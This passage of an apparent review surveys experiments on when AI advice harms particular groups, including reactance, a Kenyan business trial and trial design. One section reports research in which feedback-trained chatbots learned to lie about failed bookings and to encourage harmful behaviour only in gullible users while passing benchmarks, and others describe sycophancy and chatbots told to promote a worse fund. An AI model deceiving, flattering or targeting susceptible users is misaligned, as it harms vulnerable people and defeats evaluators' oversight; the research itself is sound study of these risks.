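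Reactance is a natural explanation, since a prediction might make people feel that the choice is no longer theirs. But the obvious way to defy a prediction is to prove it wrong, and people who saw one did not stray significantly further outside the predicted range. Among people whose predictions were right, those who had seen them gave about 5 percentage points less than those who had not. Someone who is told that she will give between 51 and 100 points, and then gives 60, has done what was predicted. She may have learned from the prediction that 60 is a normal amount to give. Gorny and colleagues found no significant difference in what participants thought others gave or considered appropriate, which counts against this second explanation without ruling it out.

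Another result is hard to explain by reactance. In a third condition, a regular user of AI tools had decided beforehand whether participants would see their predictions. Some participants learned that this "human expert" had not found the tool helpful, so they would not see a prediction. They gave about 29%, no more than the people who did see one.

Gorny and colleagues also split the sample by trait reactance. Among people who scored above the median, those who saw a prediction ended up about 4 percentage points further below the predicted range. There was no significant effect among the rest. This is limited evidence of a susceptible subgroup, because participants filled in the trait scale after making their decisions. A significant effect in only one half of a sample is also weak evidence that the halves differ, and the main analysis doesn't test the difference directly. The people who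 gave less ended up with more money, so any harm fell on the strangers.

### Self-rated experts and an assistant that sometimes stays silent

People who think they know a subject well often ignore good advice about it, and reactance is an obvious possible explanation. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such people would accept more advice from an assistant that offered it less often. The analysis covered 455 people, who each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest a retirement account. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, read advice that the researchers had prepared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could then change their answer. They never found out whether they had been right.

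The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two assistants. One gave advice on every question. The other displayed "No advice available" on two of questions 3 to 6. Its users read that it gave advice only when this would be highly valuable, but the researchers had picked the two questions at random. On two questions, the assistant that always advised recommended a good option whatever the person had chosen, so it often disagreed with people who had already answered well. On the last two questions, both assistants recommended a good option that the person had not chosen, and the researchers recorded whether the person switched to it.

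The researchers classed the participants who rated their own financial skills highest, about a quarter of the sample, as experts:

| Participants | Switched when the AI always advised | Switched when the AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.016), and the researchers had preregistered the hypothesis. The 5-point fall among non-experts was not significant on its own, so this may be a qualitative interaction, with effects in opposite directions, or an effect only among experts. The effect varied with how expert people thought they were, but not detectably with how accurate they actually were.

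The selective assistant's silences seem to have kept experts from losing patience with it. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, 57% took the always-advising assistant's advice early on, but only 41% did later. With the selective assistant, 61% took the advice before its first silence and 67% did afterwards.

The decline might be because experts react against an assistant that keeps contradicting them, or because they get tired of checking its advice against their own judgement, which Wolczynski and colleagues call cognitive burden. The study's design can't distinguish these explanations, because the assistant that always advised also disagreed with people more often, about three times in the first six questions compared with about once for the selective assistant.

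To tell these explanations apart, the researchers counted how often the always-advising assistant had disagreed with each expert. If contradiction were the problem, experts who were contradicted more often should have accepted less advice later. Instead, acceptance fell further among experts who had met three disagreements or fewer (from 57% to 38%) than among those who had met more (from 57% to 46%). The burden explanation fits this pattern better, because everyone with this assistant had the same number of recommendations to read and assess, and so would tire at roughly the same rate however often it disagreed with them.

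This check is sensible but weak, because only 55 experts had the always-advising assistant. The estimated effect of one more disagreement was close to zero, but given the standard error, each one could plausibly have cut the odds of accepting advice by about 40% or raised them by about 65%. Disagreements also weren't random, since people who answered badly met more of them and may have had better reason to take the advice. The check also covers only one source of reactance. An expert might resent an assistant that comments on every decision, even when it agrees with him. Wolczynski and colleagues did not ask participants about anger or threats to their freedom, which would have been the most direct test.

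The positive evidence for burden as the explanation is also limited. Experts reported less burden with the selective assistant (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), and non-experts reported no change. But burden accounted for only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the experts' 15-point increase. Participants rated burden at the end, so an expert who was already irritated with the assistant might have called it demanding for that reason.

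Accepting advice matters only if it leads to better decisions. On the last two questions, 87% of final answers were good among experts with the selective assistant, compared with 78% among the other experts. Much of this gap existed before they read the advice, when the figures were 71% and 65%, although an exploratory analysis that adjusted for first answers still favoured the selective assistant. Among non-experts, 85% of final answers were good with the selective assistant and 90% with the other. On the four middle questions, where the selective assistant sometimes gave no advice, the figures were 84% and 93%. Non-experts probably did worse mainly because they didn't get the advice. A real assistant would presumably withhold advice when it was likely to be wrong, so the loss might be smaller.

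The researchers excluded 145 of their 600 recruits, some for misunderstanding instructions that differed between the two conditions. This adds some further doubt, because such exclusions can make randomized groups less comparable, though the remaining groups had similar self-rated expertise, confidence and early accuracy.

### Losing trust instead of defending freedom

People can also resist an assistant because they have stopped believing it. In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT (version 4.1) about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The strongest version also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,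 beside a politician from that party.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The share of people who entirely abandoned the misconception dropped from 34% to 22%. In the transcripts, people who had read this warning wrote more and argued back more.

Arguing back is a common sign of reactance, but here lost credibility explains it at least as well. A man who learns that his financial adviser earns a commission on everything she recommends will examine her arguments more closely and object to more of them, even if she is gentle and he feels free to say no. The warnings about ChatGPT gave people the same kind of reason for doubt, without suggesting that it would restrict their choices. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warnings led people to defend their party's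 side, which is a third explanation. Ratings of anger and perceived threat would help distinguish among the three.

The explanations also call for different remedies. Softer wording might reduce reactance, but it would do little for someone who thinks the assistant is biased. She needs evidence that it isn't, and if it is biased, resisting its advice protects her.

Even after the strongest warning, the conversations moved people towards the economists' view on average, so the warning weakened persuasion but didn't reverse it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the effect did not differ significantly by party, strength of partisanship, dislike of the other party or trust in AI. Self-rated knowledge of the topic made no significant difference either, whereas self-rated expertise did in the financial experiment.

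### People who post toxic comments

People who have just had a comment removed for abuse seem likely to resent a chatbot that tries to discuss their behaviour. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested such chatbots on Reddit between August 2023 and April 2024, using OpenAI's GPT models of the time. Moderators of seven communities gave the researchers access to their records, and 893 people who had posted toxic comments took part. Some chatted with a bot that told stories, appealed to the community's norms or encouraged them to reflect. A control group agreed to take part but had no chat.

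About 21% of the conversations contained some hostility, and about as many participants reflected on their behaviour. Hostility depended heavily on the bot's approach and was as low as 11% with some approaches. But the chats did not significantly change how much toxic content people posted over the next month.

This evidence is useful because it concerns real behaviour in a group where a boomerang effect seemed likely. However, a minority could have become more abusive even though the average effect was not significant. Only 12% of the people Foote and colleagues contacted responded, and those most likely to resent a chatbot probably ignored the invitation.

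### How strong the case is for a harmed group

To show that reactance to an AI harms a particular group, a study would have to identify the group before giving any advice, measure reactance to that advice, and find that the group did worse than it would have without the AI. None of these experiments did all three.

| Experiment | Sign of reactance recorded | Group with no advice or message | Main result |
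|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Anger and perceived threat | No | Direct feedback persuaded less than polite feedback |
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | Perceived threat | No | Using AI did not change willingness to take part |
| Maier and colleagues | Annoyance, exaggeration, manipulation | Yes | No detectable difference in donations |
| Gorny and colleagues | Trait reactance, measured afterwards | Yes | People gave less after a prediction |
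| Wolczynski and colleagues | None | No | Experts accepted less advice when the AI always advised |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Arguing back | No | Warnings of bias weakened persuasion |
| Foote and colleagues | Hostility in the chats | Yes | No significant change in toxic comments |

The case is therefore weak at present. Self-rated experts are the best candidates, because three survey questions can identify them in advance and a preregistered test found the difference between them and other people. But they may have been tired rather than defiant, and there is no sign that the assistant left them worse off. Even the experts whose assistant always gave advice improved from 65% good answers before the advice to 78% after it, although their resistance made the gain smaller.

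These experiments don't rule out such a group. Most of them used short exchanges with paid volunteers, and the AI that people liked best hardly ever disagreed with them. The samples are also small for detecting one. If 5% of people reacted badly enough to harm themselves, that would be only about seven of the 144 people who talked to ChatGPT in the donation experiment, too few to show up in the average.

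## Harms that do not come from resistance

People can accept advice without annoyance and still end up worse off. They may pick an unsuitable suggestion from a reasonable list, or carry out a good one badly. The advice itself may be wrong, or the assistant may behave worse towards some users because training has taught it which users reward bad advice.

### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

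*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that AI advice can harm an identifiable group. It reports a trial that recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook adverts and followed them from May to November 2023. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés.

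The researchers gave 322 of the owners, chosen at random, a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and users could type a number to learn more about one. When the owner of a food stall beside a minibus terminus asked how to beat the competition, the assistant suggested unusual dishes, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and a cleaner kitchen. The researchers warned users that some advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow. The other 318 owners received standard business guides, which only one participant mentioned afterwards, so the comparison group was close to one that received no advice.

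Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys. The researchers combined these figures into an index of business performance. They had also planned to compare owners whose performance before the trial was below the median with owners above it:

| Group | Effect of the assistant (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
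|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | Not detectable |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| High performers | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |

The loss in one half and the gain in the other average to +0.05, so the overall result did not show the harm. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version accepted by *Management Science*, puts the low performers' loss at nearly 10% and says only that high performers "may have benefited" by over 15%.

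### How firm the two estimates are

The loss among low performers is the better-supported result. Its confidence interval excludes zero, and Otis and colleagues report in the appendix to the published version that it remains significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.02). The interval corresponds to a fall of roughly 3% to 13%, so the loss could be well below or above the 8% estimate.

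The gain among high performers is less certain. A few very successful businesses make the estimate noisy, its confidence interval includes zero, and its corrected p-value is 0.09. The difference between high and low performers is statistically significant, at 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.48). The assistant therefore probably affected the two groups differently, but it may have harmed low performers without helping high performers.

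The researchers had planned the split by earlier performance, partly because other experiments had found that AI helped weaker workers most, but they hadn't expected its result. They also tested gender and earlier use of ChatGPT as moderators and found no difference for either.

The results also depend on the outcome measure. They were weakest for the preregistered versions of the index that used a scale similar to a logarithm, which gives more weight to proportional changes. Otis and colleagues argue that this scale exaggerates the importance of businesses reporting zero revenue. This objection is reasonable, although a proportional loss arguably matters most to a poor shopkeeper.

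All the figures are self-reported, so an owner who learns from the assistant to count her costs properly might report lower profits without earning any less. But the pattern also appeared in revenue, which better cost accounting shouldn't change.

Low performance is also an imperfect marker of who was harmed. In an exploratory analysis, Otis and colleagues used machine learning to split the owners into two halves by how much they seemed likely to benefit. The half that seemed likely to benefit less lost an estimated 0.27 standard deviations, and judging by the reported proportions, about a third of that half were high performers. Withholding the assistant from low performers would therefore have failed to protect many of the people it seems to have harmed.

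### Why the explanation changed

In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues argued that low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. They scored each question by how closely its language resembled a question from a business in serious trouble rather than one with few problems. One of the highest-scoring questions came from a shop owner facing bankruptcy, while the lowest-scoring were mostly about expansion. High performers' questions scored 0.22 standard deviations lower, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.10). Some other versions of the analysis gave stronger results.

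In the later working paper, the researchers tested the idea more broadly by training a model to guess from the text of an owner's questions whether the owner was a low or high performer. The model was right 49.2% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time. It did no better with the text of the assistant's replies. If the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, the difference had to come from how they used the advice.

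The surveys asked owners to describe recent changes to their businesses. Among low performers without the assistant, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. It had no significant effect on how often high performers mentioned them. High performers with the assistant were more likely to credit the AI with a change, and the changes they described were more specific, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories.

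Discounts are a common and often sensible suggestion, but they can hurt a small shop with thin margins and few extra customers to attract. Suppose a shopkeeper buys soap for 80 shillings a bar and sells it for 100. If she cuts the price by 10%, her profit on each bar falls from 20 shillings to 10, so she has to sell twice as many bars to earn the same amount.

This explanation has better support than the first, but the researchers also arrived at it after seeing the results. They didn't show that the owners who offered discounts were the ones who lost money. The test of the questions doesn't rule out a modest difference between the groups, since the model's true accuracy could be as high as 58%. Low performers may also have chosen what they could afford rather than chosen badly, since new stock or a solar panel requires money up front and a discount doesn't.

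Reactance is a poor explanation for these results. Low performers sent the assistant about as many messages as high performers. Compared with similar owners without the assistant, they also cut prices and advertised more, which business advisers often recommend. People who resented the advice would presumably have sent fewer messages and made fewer of these changes.

### A chatbot that recommends the worse fund

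The Kenyan owners had to judge for themselves which suggestions were good. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) studied a simpler danger, in which the assistant recommends the wrong option and people take it. The experiment ran online in April and May 2026, with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini.

Participants first decided how much to invest in an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while provider B took 6 units and 3%. For someone investing $x$ units per period, the final values are in proportion to

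$$0.91\,(x - 2) \ \text{ with A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.97\,(x - 6) \ \text{ with B.}$$

Someone investing 100 units does better with B (91.2 against 89.2), and someone investing 45 does better with A (39.1 against 37.8). The two providers pay the same at just under 67 units. Since the index affects both funds equally, the worse provider for a given amount pays less whatever the market does, so choosing it is a mistake regardless of the investor's attitude to risk.

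The chatbot knew the fees and the amount each person had invested. The researchers instructed it to promote one provider, chosen at random, and didn't tell participants about the instruction. With no advice, 63.7% of people chose the better provider. With advice, the share depended heavily on which provider the adviser promoted:

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
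|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

People who used the bank's chatbot knew that the "bank", played by another participant, might earn a bonus from their choice. Knowing this didn't detectably weaken the chatbot's influence, just as labelling products as sponsored made little difference in the shopping experiment described earlier. Professional financial advisers steered people towards the worse provider about as effectively as the chatbots did, but only 200 investors took part in that comparison.

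The neutral chatbot greatly helped half of its users and badly misled the other half. If an evaluator didn't know about the hidden instructions and pooled all of these users, the chatbot would look almost harmless, because about 61% of them chose the better provider, compared with 64% of people with no advice.

Greubel and colleagues also compared people who invested at least 67 units with those who invested less. This is a proper moderator, because participants settled the amount before they saw any advice. The last column averages the two chatbot results, to estimate how people would do with an adviser that was right half the time:

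| Amount invested | No advice | Chatbot promoted the better provider | Chatbot promoted the worse provider | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 or more | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 71.7% |
| 66 or less | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 45.1% |

Such an adviser would lower the share of good choices by 16 percentage points among larger investors and raise it by 17 among smaller ones. This would be a qualitative interaction in which the more financially literate group is harmed. Bad advice can hurt people who already choose well much more than good advice can help them.

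But the larger investors may not have understood the choice as well as their results suggest. Without advice, 88% of them chose provider B, but so did 72% of the smaller investors. Many people in both groups may have chosen the provider with the lower management fee, which was right for the larger investors and wrong for the smaller ones. The comparison was exploratory, but it shows that an adviser's error rate isn't enough to predict whom its advice will harm, because the harm also depends on how people would have chosen without the advice.

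### Who says that an AI changed their mind

If following bad advice harms people, those who follow advice most readily should be most at risk. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, looked for such people among 770 Italian adults in spring 2025. Each participant had four weekly conversations with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a small model from Mistral. They discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, and then rated how much the conversation had changed their views.

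The strongest predictor of reported change was trust in language models, which participants rated before each conversation. People who were more agreeable, were more extraverted or enjoyed demanding thought more also tended to report more change. The link with enjoying demanding thought is surprising if one assumes that careful thinkers are harder to persuade.

These findings are only correlational, and the paper's title overstates them. The study had no comparison group without an AI, so we don't know how much participants would have changed their ratings anyway. People who trust AI may also be more likely to credit it with changing their minds. Participants mostly stayed close to their original level of conviction, regardless of how much influence they reported. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited finished all four conversations, and those who found the chats irritating may have dropped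 out.

The study also didn't measure whether anyone's views became more accurate. Trust probably makes people follow good advice as well as bad. A trusting group could therefore gain more than others from a reliable assistant and lose more from an unreliable one.

### An assistant that learns whom to mislead

So far, the harm has come from advice that an assistant might give to anybody. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can also produce an assistant that misleads only susceptible users, without any developer intending it. They trained models on ratings from simulated users, which were themselves language models, by repeating four steps:

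1. The assistant, initially Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talks to a large number of simulated users.
2. The users give some of its replies a thumbs up and others a thumbs down.
3. A training algorithm makes replies like the popular ones more likely and replies like the unpopular ones less likely.
4. The updated assistant talks to more users, and the cycle starts again.

Developers have good reasons to use this kind of feedback, because it is free and satisfied customers tend to come back. But it rewards whatever users like, including things that harm them. In one setting, the assistant tried to book travel and hit an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error earned poor ratings, so after some training the assistant lied and said the booking had succeeded.

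The most important experiment used therapy-like conversations. Most of the simulated users were independent and rewarded sensible replies. A minority were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for encouraging harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while continuing to give everyone else appropriate advice.

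Out of 1,000 users, an assistant that always gives sensible advice pleases 980, and one that always encourages harmful behaviour pleases 20. An assistant that can tell the two kinds of user apart can please all 1,000, so training favours using any clue that distinguishes them. The assistant still learned to target gullible users when their descriptions didn't call them gullible, so the clue didn't have to be explicit.

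Standard tests missed the problem. Williams and colleagues tested the trained assistant on existing benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When 2% of users were susceptible, it scored no differently from the original model. The test questions probably didn't contain the clues that triggered its bad behaviour. A trial that measured only the average effect could easily miss the problem too.

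Attempts to fix the problem sometimes made it harder to detect. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When another model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

Experiments with simulated users can show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it happens in practice. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice. Real people in distress may rate replies differently or not at all, and their messages may contain subtler clues. The experiment also recorded only what the assistant wrote, not how it affected readers. The models were small even for 2024, although larger ones from Google's Gemma 2 family,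 with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from user feedback.

### Flattery that people reward

Real people seem to reward flattery, which makes one assumption of the simulation more plausible. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans each talked to an AI about a conflict from their own life. One version of the AI endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved. People rated the endorsing version's replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

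Afterwards, they were also about 1 point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in two further experiments with imaginary conflicts, which involved another 1,605 people. A warm, human-like tone didn't change these effects, and neither did telling people that the replies came from a human.

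Ordinary models also often endorsed what users had done. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This is evidence that ratings can encourage flattery in a deployed product, but the update flattered users in general, which is easier to notice than misleading only a few.

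Cheng and colleagues found little evidence of a vulnerable subgroup either. They found that sycophancy had similar effects across demographic groups and personalities, and concluded that almost anyone could be susceptible. In one of the experiments with imaginary conflicts, people with more positive attitudes to AI became more convinced that they were right. This fits the Italian finding about trust, but it was one result among many tests.

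It is also unclear whether the flattery left anyone worse off, because the experiments had no neutral condition. The disapproving AI may have made people more willing to make amends while the endorsing AI had no effect. The researchers left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. A control group with no chat would have avoided that problem.

Some of the people who discussed their own conflicts may have been right not to apologise. The paper's title refers to dependence, but the experiments measured only whether people wanted to use the AI again after a single session. A lonely person who returns every night might be affected quite differently.

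### Telling these harms apart from reactance

Suppose a trial of a money assistant finds that people who are behind on a loan do worse with it than without it. Reactance and the other causes predict different things about how that happened:

| Cause of the harm | What the harmed people do | What else the trial should find | A change that should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Ignore or defy good advice | More anger and a stronger sense of threat | Gentler wording |
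| Poor choice or execution | Follow some of the advice, but choose badly or carry it out badly | Similar advice to people who did well | Fewer, more specific suggestions, or practical help |
| Wrong advice | Do what the assistant recommended | Losses concentrated where the advice was wrong | More accurate advice |
| Targeting of susceptible users | Do what the assistant encouraged, and often rate it highly | Worse advice to some users than to others with the same problem | Training that doesn't reward harmful replies |

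To use these predictions, researchers need to save the conversations and have experts judge the advice without knowing how each person fared. They also need to record what people did afterwards and measure anger and perceived threat soon after the advice. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute, because people may be pleased with advice that harms them.

People who score high on trait reactance should also do worst if the harm comes from rejecting good advice, but should be protected if it comes from accepting bad advice. Researchers could check which pattern appears by measuring the trait before a trial, provided that they also know which advice was good.

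Comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't is a weaker test than randomizing a feature of the assistant, because people choose whether to follow advice. A shopkeeper may offer discounts because her sales are already falling, which would make discounts look harmful even if they helped. An experiment could randomly assign users to get gentle or blunt wording, or one suggestion or five. Gentler wording should reduce harm from reactance, but it could increase harm from wrong advice by persuading more people to take it.

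Targeting is the hardest to detect this way, because a trial may include very few of the people an assistant has learned to mislead. A more direct check is to send the assistant the same question from simulated users with different personal details.

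## Designing a randomized trial of a conversational assistant

Simulated users can show what an assistant writes to different people, but researchers need a randomized trial to measure how its replies affect them. Three large trials show how much the measured effects depend on the trial's design.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2025 study in which the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group chatted about hobbies.

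The second trial, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the main analysis. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) adds details of how the trial ran. In the third, the Google DeepMind research by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence people's decisions.

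| | Luettgau and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o (version of 13 May 2024) | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro |
| What chance decided | Three features of the model's instructions | Text or one of two voice styles, and the kind of topic | Whether the model had orders to manipulate |
| Comparison condition | Chat about hobbies | No group without a chatbot | One-sided information cards |
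| Exposure | One 20-minute chat | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | One chat of at least five exchanges |
| Last measurement | Two to three weeks later | End of the four weeks | Straight after the chat |

### What to randomize

The most direct design is to randomize who gets access to the assistant, as the Kenyan business trial did. The difference in outcomes between the two groups then estimates the effect of having access, whether people use the assistant a lot, a little or never.

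The main weakness of this design is that people in the comparison group can use another chatbot. Suppose an assistant lowers the financial security scores of people who are behind on a loan by 6 points. If a third of the comparison group use a similar chatbot on their own and also lose 6 points, that group's average falls by 2, and the measured harm is 4 points instead of 6. This is a realistic worry, since 47% of the people in the OpenAI and MIT trial already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. Researchers should at least ask both groups what other AI they used.

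A trial can instead randomize the system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. Luettgau and colleagues varied whether the prompt stressed safety, whether it asked for concrete, actionable advice, and whether it included personal information about the participant. The two options for each feature made eight advice conditions, and the hobby chat was the ninth condition. Combining features this way lets every participant in the eight advice conditions count towards all three comparisons.

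Only personal information detectably changed the share of people who said they had followed the advice (77.7% with it, 73.6% without). But a null result for a prompt means little unless the prompt changed what the model wrote. The request for actionable advice raised the share of replies that contained advice by only 0.02, while the gap between the advice chats and the hobby chats was 0.52. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the effect of advice that is actually more actionable.

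A trial with personalisation switched off could miss harmed groups. An assistant that knows nothing about its users has fewer clues for treating them differently, so it may not show the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced in simulations.

Tone is harder to randomize on its own. The OpenAI and MIT trial assigned people to text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more engaging voice. The prompts for the two voices changed both how the model sounded and what it said, so either could explain a difference between them. Phang and colleagues also mention that, because of a platform limitation, people assigned to a voice could still type. If many did, the groups' experiences were more alike than intended, which would make any harm from a voice harder to detect.

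### What the comparison group gets

A trial of cancer-screening advice shows how much the choice of comparison group can change a result. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run in May and June 2025 with 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. Some talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot about screening. Others read a single message by GPT-4.1, a patient leaflet written by experts, or a short story unrelated to cancer. All rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to take a stool test within a year.

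| Chatbot compared with | Approximate effect of the chatbot on the rating |
|---|---|
| Short story | +14 |
| Expert leaflet | +6 |
| Single AI message | +1 (not detectably different from zero) |

Both a company advertising the first row and a critic citing the last would be telling the truth. Some of the 6 points in the second row may be due to tailoring rather than a difference between AI and experts, because the model tailored its messages to each reader's age and gender, while the leaflet was the same for everyone.

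Luettgau and colleagues chose hobby chats as the comparison to separate the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of having a pleasant conversation. Straight after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than people who had discussed a hobby (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). This difference could reflect a small harm from discussing problems, but the researchers think the hobby chats lifted people's mood, in which case those who discussed a problem may have felt no worse than before they started.

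GPT-4o also gave advice in the hobby chats, and 59.5% of the hobby group later said they had followed it, compared with 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem. Since the 16-point gap is between two kinds of advice, it understates how much people do because a chatbot suggested it.

Giving both groups a chat also hides any harm from chatting itself. In every condition, between 6% and 8% of participants got worse on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety. Because the rates were so similar, talking about a problem was probably not much worse than talking about a hobby. But some people's mood would have worsened over those weeks anyway, and without a group that had no chat, nobody can tell whether the 6–8% consists only of those people or also includes people harmed by either kind of chat.

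This problem is worse in the OpenAI and MIT trial, because every participant used a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The simplest remedy is to have two comparison groups, one with no chat and one with a neutral chat of the same length. The first shows whether people are better off with the assistant than without it, and the second shows how much of the difference comes from what the assistant says about their problem. On a fixed budget, the extra group would leave fewer people in each. If there is money for only one comparison group, the no-chat group seems better for detecting harm.

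### How much people use the assistant

A single 20-minute chat can show whether people act on advice, but it shows little about harms that take time to develop, such as dependence or gradually losing touch with friends. Four weeks is better, but Phang and colleagues warn that even this may be too short.

The length of a trial is also a poor measure of how much people used the assistant. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the 5 minutes the researchers required, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. Heavier users ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their levels at the start of the trial.

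This doesn't show that using a chatbot more causes more harm, because heavy use of ChatGPT wasn't randomly assigned. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to a chatbot more and also feel lonelier, both because of the breakup. People who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot more, though the correlation was weak (−0.09). To test whether heavy use does harm, researchers should randomize something that changes use, such as a daily time limit or a reminder to come back.

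Requiring people to use an assistant can also cause harm that ordinary use would not. Someone who would normally close the app after one patronising reply has to keep returning to it for 28 days to receive $100, and the trial may then record the annoyance and low mood that result. The people most at risk in ordinary life may be those who would use the assistant for three hours a night, which a 5-minute requirement doesn't reproduce. Access without a required minimum is closer to real use, though some participants will then hardly use the assistant.

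### What to measure

Akbulut and colleagues measured both beliefs and actions, which is a strength because people may agree with a chatbot and then do nothing. On public policy, participants rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to Gemini. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to what they thought was a real campaign group. In the finance studies, they split an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake some of a bonus on their choice.

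The main belief measures could miss a boomerang effect, however. Where the model tried to push people further in the direction they already leaned, the researchers recorded whether each person's belief had strengthened. A woman who starts at 60 and drops to 20 after hearing the model's case for going higher counts as "not strengthened", just like a woman who stays at 60. If 30 in 100 people strengthen their belief after either reading cards or talking to the model, the two conditions get the same score, even if the model also drives 20 people the other way. Researchers looking for a harmed group should also report how many people moved away from the recommendation, and how far.

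A change in the split also shows only that the model influenced people, not that it left them worse off, because neither fund was clearly the wrong choice for everyone. The researchers chose this design deliberately, since causing participants real harm would be unethical. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, one provider always paid less for a given investment. This design avoids the problem because choosing that provider is clearly a mistake, and researchers can keep the sums small.

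### Why results didn't carry over between settings

The influence of Gemini 3 Pro depended heavily on the subject:

- In finance, people who talked to the model changed their minds and staked their bonus more often than people who read cards.
- On public policy, they changed their minds and signed petitions more often, but did not donate detectably more often.
- In health, only the version with orders to manipulate changed more minds than the cards did, and neither version detectably changed what people did.

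A developer who had tested the model only on health would have concluded that it was weakly persuasive. But that result may be due as much to how the study was run as to the subject. As described earlier, the comparison cards were unusually persuasive on health. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of its safety training. In addition, participants chose their own health topic but were randomly assigned a policy to discuss.

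Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret, because the researchers adapted the tasks to each country. Indian participants might argue about farm subsidies while British participants argued about a different policy. If the results differ, the cause could be the people, the policy or the way the model argues about that policy. To find out whether one group is more easily influenced than another, a trial has to give both groups the same task, comparison condition and outcome measure, and compare the effect sizes.

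### When to measure it

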